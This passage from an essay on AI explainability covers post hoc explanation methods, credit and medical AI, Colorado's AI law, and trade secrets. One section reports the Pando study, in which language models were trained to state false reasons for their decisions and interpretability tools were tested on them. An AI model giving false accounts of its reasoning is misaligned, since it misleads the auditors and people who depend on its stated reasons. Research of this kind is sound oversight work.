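| Built from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

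Selbæk and Hammer write in their results that none of the explanation-based predictors "approaches the black box", but in their discussion they call the gap small. They say the evidence leans against Rudin, because a firm can keep the accurate model and give up little of what an interpretable one would have shown. The gap for SHAP is modest at 0.022, or 22 more misranked pairs per thousand, though that is about ten times the EBM's shortfall on the home-equity data. The gap for LIME is 0.072, which is not small.

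The comparison with the GAM seems more important. The SHAP curves convey about as much as the GAM does, but the GAM's curves are the actual basis of its decisions. The study attributes the remaining gap to interactions between inputs, which no sum of single-input curves can show. So the SHAP curves leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate than the GAM. An applicant refused because of an unusual combination of facts wouldn't find that combination in the curves. An EBM that includes a few pairs of inputs might recover some of the accuracy and also display those pairs.

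The researchers also measured how well the curves reproduced the black boxes' own outputs. SHAP's curves captured about 80 per cent of the variation in those outputs, and LIME's captured 54 per cent. LIME's figure rose to 76 per cent when the researchers rescaled its curves, so much of its error came from getting the size of the effects wrong.

Finally, they deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six quality measures scored the intact versions higher. The best existing measure did so 98 per cent of the time and their own 97 per cent. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs did so only about a third of the time. A regulator that used only such measures could reward the worse explanations.

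### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial uses of explanation. A developer looking for mistakes in a classifier wants the most informative explanation available. A bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it against the bank.

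The group's experiments suggest that the bank would have plenty to choose from:

- Four methods explained the same model's prediction about the same person's income. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of 12 inputs, while a counterfactual-based method gave the most to the ninth.
- In the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
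- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree credit model also worked for a logistic regression.

Methods can disagree and still all be correct. The applicant's income counted for +20, −5 or +5 depending on the comparison, and each figure was the correct answer to a different question. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things, and argue from this that a complicated model has no single true reason against which a judge could check the bank's choice.

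They also argue that an examiner must at least be able to send the model test cases to check whether an explanation reflects the model at all. But an examiner who can do that can test directly for discrimination and ignore the explanation. Full access to the code would expose crude manipulation, but it wouldn't settle which of several reasonable methods the bank should have used. They conclude that post hoc explanations can't fulfill their legal purpose in adversarial settings.

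This is a strong argument against letting a firm choose its own explanations and then treating them as evidence that its model is fair. The firm can also deliberately produce explanations that hide a model's bias, and someone who sees only the explanations may never notice. An applicant cannot tell from a letter whether the model it describes is the one that rejected her, and keeping the model hidden makes this problem worse.

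The conclusion still goes too far in two respects. Even if an explanation is useless to an examiner who can test the model, it may be valuable to an applicant who can't, because it may be the only thing that alerts her to a false record. Some reasons are also better than others, even if there is no single true one. The explanation based on her address is false, and a regulator could rule out many of the bank's other choices by fixing the method, the comparison group and the number of reasons in advance. The bank could still influence the explanations through its choice of model, but it would have less freedom to select them case by case.

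Bordt's group thinks interpretable models would be less open to manipulation, but admits it knows of no research testing this in adversarial settings. The example of the invented lender gives some reason to doubt it. The lender's formula is as interpretable as a model can be, but if the lender keeps it secret, it can still choose whether to cite the missed payment or the income of 80,000 in its explanation. Interpretability protects the applicant from that choice only if she, or someone acting for her, can see the model.

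### When a language model's stated reasons are false

A language model can explain its own decisions, but the explanation may be false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether tools that examine a model's internal workings help with this problem. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. They trained some copies to state the true rule, some to state a false rule based on unrelated facts, and some to give no reasons.

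Another language model then acted as the investigator. It received ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to work out the rule and predict the decisions in 90 other cases. The table shows how often it was right, in per cent.

| Extra information | Trained to give true reasons | Trained to give no reasons | Trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
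| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When the stated reasons were true, they helped the investigator more than any tool did. With false reasons, it did slightly worse than with no extra information, but the difference was within the margin of error of about two points either way. The false reasons still misled it, since it cited the irrelevant facts more often than chance would predict.

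Gradient methods estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the answer. The best of them, relevance patching, added about four to six points, and a plainer one added about three. Circuit tracing, which maps how components inside the network influence one another, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the other non-gradient tools that Zhong and colleagues tried. Their analysis suggests that many of the unhelpful tools mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them.

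Even relevance patching found the relevant facts better than it recovered the rule. On the models that gave no reasons, it raised the investigator's score for naming the right facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but predictions improved by less than five points because the exact cut-offs were hard to work out. When a rule used four facts, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent, not far above guessing.

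The models had only two billion parameters, and real decisions rarely depend on a few neatly labelled facts. Zhong's team argues that this makes the failures more worrying, because real audits are harder. That seems fair, though the tools that failed might do better on other models or with an investigator who could choose which cases to test. The gradient methods also need access to the model's weights. An outsider who can only ask questions has only the model's answers, and in this experiment the stated reasons helped only when they were true.

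## The argument that explanation requirements hold back innovation

Premise A3 of the accuracy claim is that explanation duties do more harm than good. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argued this shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) predicted that the law would leave Europe with "second-tier status" in the AI economy. *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive* (Chivot and Castro, 2019) repeated the warning.

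At its strongest, the argument combines four premises:

- Explanation rules keep the most accurate models off the market.
- People then go without benefits they would have had, such as a correct diagnosis.
- Compliance costs money, and small firms can least afford it.
- The rules apply a stricter standard to machines than to the people who would otherwise decide, and those people may be worse at it.

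The last premise makes the others more serious. A bank that replaces a neural network with an explainable boosting machine to comply with a rule might lose only a little accuracy, but it could lose much more if the rule pushes it back to a loan officer's judgement.

### Whether the rules exclude the best models

Wallace and Castro argue that the more variables a model uses, and the more complex the links between them, the harder it is for a person to see how it reached a decision. They argue that a right to an explanation therefore limits how sophisticated a model can be. They particularly worried that a court might read the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" as a duty to explain exactly how a model reached each decision.

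Wallace and Castro acknowledge that this worry depends on a strict reading of the law. The EU's data-protection advisory group had told companies to say what data their algorithms use and to explain in general terms how the algorithms reach decisions. Wallace and Castro call this reading "objectively reasonable" but object that it doesn't rule out a stricter one. They propose that a basic description of the algorithm and its data should be enough. So they mostly object to legal uncertainty and very detailed explanations. Under their proposal, the refused applicant would still learn very little, since she couldn't tell from "we consider income and payment history" that one missed payment made the difference.

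Whether a rule excludes a model depends on the kind of rule. The clearest example of a ban on opaque models is a proposal by a House of Lords committee, quoted in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018). The committee wanted no AI system to have a substantial impact on someone's life without "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. In medicine, law and finance, it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI even if that made it less accurate.

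| Kind of rule | What a firm must do | Examples | Effect on an opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on opaque models | Use only models it can fully explain | The House of Lords committee's 2018 proposal | Excludes it |
| Duty to give reasons | Tell people how or why a decision went against them | The GDPR, American credit-denial notices, Colorado's 2026 act | Allows it if the firm can produce adequate reasons |
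| Duty to document | Record uses, data, tests and known limits | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, Colorado's 2024 and 2026 acts | Allows it |

One law can contain more than one kind of duty. The AI Act, for instance, also includes a right to an explanation in some cases.

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model matters directly only under a ban on black-box models. A firm that must give reasons for its decisions can keep its black box and use a post hoc method, and a firm that must document its model can describe its tests without explaining individual predictions. But a strict duty to give reasons could have the same effect as a ban. If a regulator accepted only complete and faithful explanations, a lender could still use an EBM, but no one could use a large language model. This is the strongest form of the first premise, and it gives lawmakers a good reason to specify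 what counts as an adequate explanation.

### What patients could lose

The argument is strongest in medicine, where doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone could explain them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. On this view, hospitals should judge a system by how well it performs in careful tests, and refusing a more accurate system because nobody can explain it leads to avoidable deaths.

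A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 illustrates the kind of innovation at stake. Its benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates AI models to act like a panel of clinicians.

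According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of these cases. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. The 47-point gap on the hard cases between the system and physicians with references is far larger than any difference between an EBM and a neural network in the medical datasets described earlier.

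An interpretable model could not easily replace Microsoft's MAI-DxO, because most of the system's accuracy probably comes from the language models it coordinates. In the 2025 tests, the coordination method raised the accuracy of ready-made language models by an average of 11 percentage points. If a law had kept MAI-DxO from being used with patients, the loss might have been severe.

The House of Lords proposal might well have held back innovation. The system's questions and test orders show a doctor what evidence it gathered, but they don't fully explain how the underlying networks weighed that evidence.

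The existing laws are much less of an obstacle. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions covers only those based solely on automated processing, so it shouldn't apply when a doctor considers the system's suggestion and then makes an independent diagnosis. If a hospital let the system decide alone, the patient could have a right to human review and to information about the system's logic. Colorado's new act largely exempts healthcare providers covered by the federal health-privacy law, and it exempts medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration from most of its requirements. The AI Act's high-risk rules, which don't apply yet, would require documentation and human oversight, but not a model that people can read.

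The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how well the system works on real patients. Microsoft tested it in a simulation, which can't measure whether patients recover, and compared it with individual generalists, although specialists would normally handle cases this hard. People who value accuracy over explanation should also want the study that the company plans at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

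Testing can miss dangerous errors, however. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk was accurate about the past, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them. Defenders of black boxes correctly say that the mistake would be to use such a model for a different task, deciding who needs intensive care. But a test on old hospital records would have confirmed the pattern. A trial on new patients might have exposed the problem, but only by letting some of them die, whereas doctors could spot it in a readable model before anyone used it.

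Accuracy also doesn't help patients if doctors ignore the system. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that preferring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Suppose doctors alone are right 70 per cent of the time, a black box 90 per cent and an interpretable system 85 per cent. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases and the interpretable system in all of them, patients get the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time with the black box and 85 per cent with the interpretable system. If doctors followed both equally often, the black box would be better.

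This is a good argument for measuring how doctors and systems perform together, but it doesn't establish that the model must be interpretable. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make such teams more accurate. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but doesn't extend it to every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. That distinction seems right, because a doctor can order another test before acting on a doubtful suggestion.

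Wallace and Castro also argue that explanations matter less when someone can test a black box's conclusion independently, as a doctor can by taking a biopsy of a mole the system has classified as cancerous. This supports their case in medicine but weakens it in lending, because a lender that turns an applicant down never finds out whether she would have repaid that loan. Her best chance of exposing a mistake is to learn the reason for the decision and check it against her own records.

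### Compliance costs and small firms

Small firms have good reason to worry about fixed costs. If a system that explains decisions costs €100,000 to build and check, a lender that makes a million decisions pays 10 cents per decision, while one that makes 1,000 pays €100.

Penalties can also fall harder on small firms. Wallace and Castro point out that the GDPR's highest fines are 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater. For a firm with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum is four years' revenue, whereas for one with €50 billion it is about two weeks' revenue. Regulators can impose far less, but a cautious small firm might still decide to avoid the risk.

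Explaining a decision can also be cheap, as with the hypothetical lender's formula. A small firm can avoid much of the expense by choosing a simpler model, and it may not lose much accuracy, though it would still need someone who could check the model. If it buys a model instead, the law can assign part of the work to the vendor, which can spread the cost across its customers. Colorado's new act, for example, requires developers to give their business customers the information they need to make their own disclosures.

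The evidence on how much explanation requirements hold back innovation is weak. Wallace and Castro do not quantify the effect. Some economists have found that venture investment in European technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect, but this finding can't separate the effect of explanation requirements from that of the law's other rules. Wallace and Castro list nine features of the law that affect AI, including the right to an explanation, human review, the right to have data erased, limits on reusing data and controls on sending it abroad. The limits on reusing data could lead a firm to abandon a project even if it had no duty to explain its system.

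A better study would compare firms that had to explain their decisions with similar firms with similar data that did not. It would measure spending on staff time and software, and record whether firms had switched to less accurate models or dropped products. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that explanation duties cost small firms more per decision, but there is little basis for saying that they have noticeably slowed AI development.

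### Whether people face the same standard

Human decision-makers are often opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues describe evidence that people misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who thinks a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one with a human credit checker. The checker would probably give income as the reason and might sincerely believe it. Wallace and Castro add that a rule that covers only algorithms may lead firms to use people instead, even where people are less accurate and more biased.

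Zerilli's group supports a right to an explanation but objects to rules that demand an account of a model's inner workings. Their standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations of behaviour based on physics, design, or beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason would answer most people's questions better than a description of her neurons. Similarly, an applicant needs to know which facts counted against her, and a list of the model's weights would not help. This argument counts against the House of Lords proposal but supports a duty like Colorado's.

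Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human and AI opacity carry different risks. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and predictable. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may discriminate in ways no person would. Hill seems too generous in calling human opacity safe, given how much harm ordinary prejudice has done. But lenders and courts have long experience with human error, and much less with the errors of a particular new model.

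Some questions also require an explanation of a system's design. On Lion Air Flight 610, an automated system pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle, and 189 people died. Zerilli and colleagues recommend reasons like "The system took the nose to be too high." That reason doesn't reveal that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which engineers needed to know to prevent another crash. Engineers can inspect and change a control system in ways they can't with a pilot's brain, so it is fair to require a fuller explanation from the system than from a pilot when an investigator needs it.

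A flawed lending model can also harm more applicants than a prejudiced loan officer, because it can make the same mistake at every branch of a bank.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the double standard by applying a duty to the decision, whether a person or a model makes it. Wallace and Castro recommend this, and US rules on credit-denial notices already take this approach. A bank then couldn't avoid giving reasons by replacing its model with a loan officer.

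### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

The argument has been tested politically in Colorado, which in 2024 became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. It would have required firms to take care to avoid discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess their systems' impact every year.

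Colorado's AI Act never took effect. According to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026), critics said the law was unworkable, would stifle innovation and burdened smaller companies disproportionately. Governor Jared Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. The Trump administration argued that such state laws threatened American competitiveness and forced developers to take race and sex into account. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case.

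In May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which both houses had passed by overwhelming majorities. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Firms must still tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against them, the firm must explain it and the system's role within 30 days. People can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Levi and Ghaemmaghami call the right to human review new, but the 2024 act already provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

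If the invented lender operated in Colorado, it could meet these duties easily. It would write to the refused applicant, let her correct her payment record and have an employee review the case. That employee must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score, and the formula supplies that information. A lender that used a neural network could keep using it, but would probably need a post hoc method to identify those factors. If the method wrongly identified her address as a principal factor, the reviewer could also reach the wrong conclusion. The act doesn't require either lender to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets.

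Critics of Colorado's law argued that the law as a whole would hold back innovation, yet the legislature kept the duty to explain and removed most of the rest. This is decent evidence that explanation was one of the easier duties for industry to accept. It is weaker evidence that explanation costs companies little, because the federal government objected mainly to the discrimination duties, and lawmakers may have been responding to that pressure.

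The new duty may also be easier to accept because it requires less. The 2024 act required firms to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, while its replacement requires a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The state's attorney general must write rules on what that description has to contain. If "an automated score contributed to our decision" is enough, compliance will cost very little, but an applicant rejected over two missed payments won't know to check whether she really missed them.

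## Explanation as infrastructure for trust

Some supporters of explanation duties think explanations could do for AI what published accounts do for lending. A bank can lend to a company whose factories its staff have never visited because the company publishes accounts in a standard form and an outside auditor checks them. Preparing accounts costs money, but far fewer strangers would lend without them. Similarly, the hospital that buys a diagnostic system, the insurer that covers it, the regulator that approves it and the doctor who uses it all have to rely on something they didn't build. If they can't judge it, some will refuse a good system and others will accept a bad one. On this view, explanation is infrastructure they all share, and requiring it could widen the use of AI.

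On this argument, firms should have a duty to provide explanations because each firm pays for its own while much of the benefit goes to others. A company's financial accounts are also more useful when investors can compare them with its rivals'.

Public officials and researchers have made parts of this case. In the speech *AI and Central Banking*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) said that financial firms can benefit from generative AI in the long run only if, among other things, its decisions are explainable and replicable. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents explanation as a way to verify AI systems as well as trust them, but says that explanation methods have limits. Rudin argues that interpretable models can be used in high-stakes settings where black boxes can't.

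McKinsey's *Building AI trust* also describes explanation as a "strategic enabler of adoption, trust, and ultimately business success", though McKinsey advises companies on AI and so stands to gain if they agree. In its 2024 survey, 40 per cent of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce it. The survey suggests that companies worry about opacity, but it doesn't establish that it stops them from buying.

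Barr reported that three in four large companies were using generative AI in 2024, although nobody could fully explain it. Financial firms mostly used it for tasks such as searching documents and dealing with customers, and were still experimenting with AI for credit decisions and trading. The argument that trust depends on explanation therefore looks more plausible for decisions with serious consequences than for AI in general.

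### Finding errors before they do harm

The pneumonia model came out of a 1990s research project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. Other researchers on the project trained a set of readable rules on the same records, including a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma patients had survived because they received intensive care. The researchers realised that the network had probably learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they didn't know what else the network had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

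Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015, using a GAM that included terms for some pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as the black-box models they compared it with. It also learned the asthma pattern, and a similar one for heart disease, but this time an expert could see the error and remove or redraw that part of the model without changing the rest.

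So the most accurate model had gone unused because it was opaque, and a readable one removed that obstacle. This fits the infrastructure argument, but the result depended on what the doctors already knew. They noticed the asthma rule because they knew asthma is dangerous, and they might have accepted an equally false pattern for an obscure blood test.

Rudin's manhole project in New York had a similar benefit. Because her team used logistic regression, it could show the power company's engineers which facts raised a manhole's predicted risk. The engineers' comments helped the team find problems in the data and define the task better. Rudin says this process made the project more accurate overall, though she doesn't give a figure. A benchmark can't measure this benefit because it gives every model the same finished dataset.

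A sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital software, shows what can happen without such a review. According to Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability*, a 2021 investigation found that the model performed worse than the company claimed and wore clinicians out with false alarms. It also relied on signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Such an alert may be correct, but the doctor learns little from it. Investigators could discover the poor performance by testing the model on patients, but a list of its inputs would have helped a hospital spot the circular reasoning before buying the model.

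### Telling good systems from bad

The hospital faces a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad car), but the buyer doesn't.

Suppose a good diagnostic system is worth €100,000 to a hospital and costs €70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth €20,000 and costs €10,000. Half the systems on sale are good, but hospitals can't tell which. A hospital will then pay at most the average value:

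0.5 × €100,000 + 0.5 × €20,000 = €60,000

A good supplier would lose €10,000 at that price, so it leaves the market. Hospitals realise that only bad systems remain and won't pay more than €20,000. No hospital gets a good system, although each values one at €30,000 more than it costs to supply. If 80 per cent of the systems had been good, hospitals would have paid up to €84,000 and the good suppliers would have stayed. In this example, the market for good systems collapses when their share falls below 62.5 per cent.

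In theory, no law is needed to prevent this. If proof of quality is cheap, the best suppliers will provide it, buyers will become suspicious of the rest, and the next best will have to provide it too. But *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that real sellers disclose selectively. An AI company can advertise the benchmarks on which it does well and leave out the others.

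They also tested how 330 people behaved as buyers in a simulated market. Over 30 rounds, participants assessed loan applications, checked photographs of skin for signs of cancer, and judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In each round they could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score. The score was only a partial guide, because a third of the lemons had a high score.

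| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a high-scoring system was good | Extra correct answers per ten questions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 in 3 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The scores helped people avoid lemons, but had no clear effect on how often they used AI. Use rose in another group, who faced nine lemons and also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data. With both scores, they could identify the good system with certainty. They handed over 58 per cent of their decisions, compared with about a third among people in the same market who had less information. They answered the rest of the questions themselves, even though the good system was right nine times in ten.

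The experiment gives some support to the idea that information about quality can widen use, but the information has to be very good. Prices were fixed, so the experiment couldn't test whether good suppliers would leave. Participants saw quality scores but no explanation of how any system reached its answers.

Trustworthy test results may therefore matter more to a buyer than explanations. Independent audits, covered in a later section, could supply those results. Explanations add most when a test result is misleading, as it might have been for the sepsis model. A buyer couldn't tell from a high score on old hospital records that the model had flagged patients only after a doctor suspected sepsis.

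### Correcting a decision: American credit since the 1970s

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders to explain credit refusals. The lender sends an adverse action notice, a letter that gives the principal reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant how to request them.

Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, explains that if a credit report influenced the decision, the lender has to name the company that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute anything false in it. Suppose one of the two missed payments on the refused applicant's record belongs to someone with a similar name. Because the lender gave "missed payments" as a reason and named the reporting company, she knows what to check and which company's report to request. Once the company corrects the record, her score rises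 from 550 to 585, and she can apply again and get the loan.

Automated scoring spread widely under this duty. Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose credit score in 1989, and Barr mentions that another Federal Reserve governor was discussing AI in consumer lending in 1997. This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that a duty to give reasons prevents lenders from automating.

It's much less clear that the duty helped automation to spread. Scoring is cheaper than paying loan officers, so lenders might have adopted it just as quickly without having to explain their decisions. We can't observe what would have happened in the United States without the duty. The duty may also have encouraged lenders to keep using scorecards, which produce reasons easily, when they might otherwise have moved to more complex models. On the credit data described earlier, they would have given up little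 accuracy by keeping scorecards that used curves, but more if the scorecards used only straight lines.

The duty is also modest, since a lender can meet it with a few main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rules, tried to settle how accurate those reasons have to be when the model is complex with two pieces of guidance. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender using AI can't tick a reason on the agency's sample form unless it is the real one.

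The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and lists them in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't repeal the duty, because the circulars only set out how the agency read the law. The agency has since changed Regulation B, which implements the act. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, in force since July 21, 2026, and none of them concerns refusal notices. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two community organisations sued in October over the changes.

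Lenders must therefore still give reasons, but they no longer have the agency's specific warning about AI. Without it, a lender that uses a neural network could pick "insufficient income" from the form, and the refused applicant would check her payslips and never find the false missed payment.

The agency removed Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, the doctrine that a lender can be liable for a policy that harms a protected group even if it didn't intend to discriminate. An applicant can't detect such harm from her own notice, because that requires comparing outcomes across thousands of applications.

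The appeal route also has gaps. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a borrower refused over her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the state's new law will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, which should close part of this gap there.

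Even with a complete list of the data, an applicant can correct only factual errors. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. That seems right for lending, where an accurate explanation can show that two missed payments caused the refusal, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

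### More trust and better-placed trust

McKinsey counts user confidence and adoption among the benefits of explanation. But a false explanation can also make people confident, and a lender's staff would be worse off if it persuaded them to follow bad advice. People's trust in a system should depend on whether its advice is right.

Researchers call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is easiest to test when a person's first judgement differs from the AI's. If a loan officer already plans to refuse an applicant and the model also recommends refusal, their agreement doesn't show whether the officer relied on the model, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

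Two well-known experiments from 2021 were discouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Showing them how the model worked could make them less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the apartment. The model was a simple weighted sum, so the problem isn't confined to post hoc explanations.

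More recently, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. The system assessed each car's photographs and its specifications, then combined the two assessments. Some participants also got a written explanation, some saw the two assessments separately, and some got both. The table gives the results in per cent.

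| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 69.9 | 40.0 |
| Written explanation | 74.6 | 37.7 |
| Combined assessment only | 69.8 | 41.9 |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7 | 35.8 |

Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, because people followed a mostly accurate system more often. People didn't get measurably better at telling good advice from bad, and the small drop in how often they overrode the system could have been due to chance.

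The separate assessments had a more worrying effect. People accepted more correct advice but also caught fewer errors. With a system that was right three times in four, the net result was a gain of about two points, too small to distinguish from chance. If the system had been right only half the time and people had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by 0.6 points:

0.5 × 4.9 − 0.5 × 6.1 = −0.6

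Nearly all the change came from cases where the two assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, participants behaved much as they did without seeing them. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same underlying model, so they could easily share a mistake.

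The participants were ordinary people who got no feedback on their answers, and professional car dealers might have done better. Explanations have helped in some studies. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. But Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further on average.

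These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, because the doctors there had a different task. They were reviewing a whole model before anyone used it, and could compare its rules with what they knew about asthma. The people judging cars had to accept or reject one piece of advice at a time. The explanations showed how the system had produced its advice, but contained no new facts about the car. Mishra and colleagues think this may be why their participants got no better at spotting errors, and cite work by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggesting that explanations help most when people can use them to verify an answer.

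Explanations are a better basis for trust when people can check them, like the reasons American lenders must already give applicants. An applicant told that she missed two payments can compare this with her bank statements, even if she knows nothing about credit models. A patient told which part of a scan influenced a diagnosis usually has nothing to compare it with. The explanation may only make her more willing to accept the result, and she would probably learn more from how often the system had been right about patients like her.

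## Trade secrets and the legal duty to explain

An applicant can check a lender's reasons only if the lender gives her enough detail, and firms sometimes withhold that detail as a trade secret. The secrecy claim is that a firm can't account for its model without revealing such secrets. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on several of these disputes, usually with options besides publishing the model or leaving it unexamined.

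### What a trade secret is

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

American law uses a similar test. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that specific details, such as a recipe, qualify more easily than general information, because general information gives competitors less to copy. The invented lender could probably claim the numbers 0.625 and −35 as trade secrets, but would struggle to claim the fact that it considers income and missed payments, because most lenders do.

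Trade-secret law protects the lender against theft and breach of confidence, but it doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same formula independently or reverse-engineering it from a lawfully purchased product. A patent does stop independent inventors from using the invention, but it normally expires after 20 years, and the inventor has to publish how the invention works.

Software patents also became harder to get in the United States after the Supreme Court ruled in *Alice* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. In 2016 Congress gave owners of trade secrets a federal right to sue. According to Boing Boing (2018), software companies then switched aggressively from patents to secrecy. In Jenner & Block's *Partner Jason Bradford Discusses AI and Trade Secret Protection with Law360*, Bradford says many companies find secrecy more reliable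 because patent and copyright law is unclear about AI.

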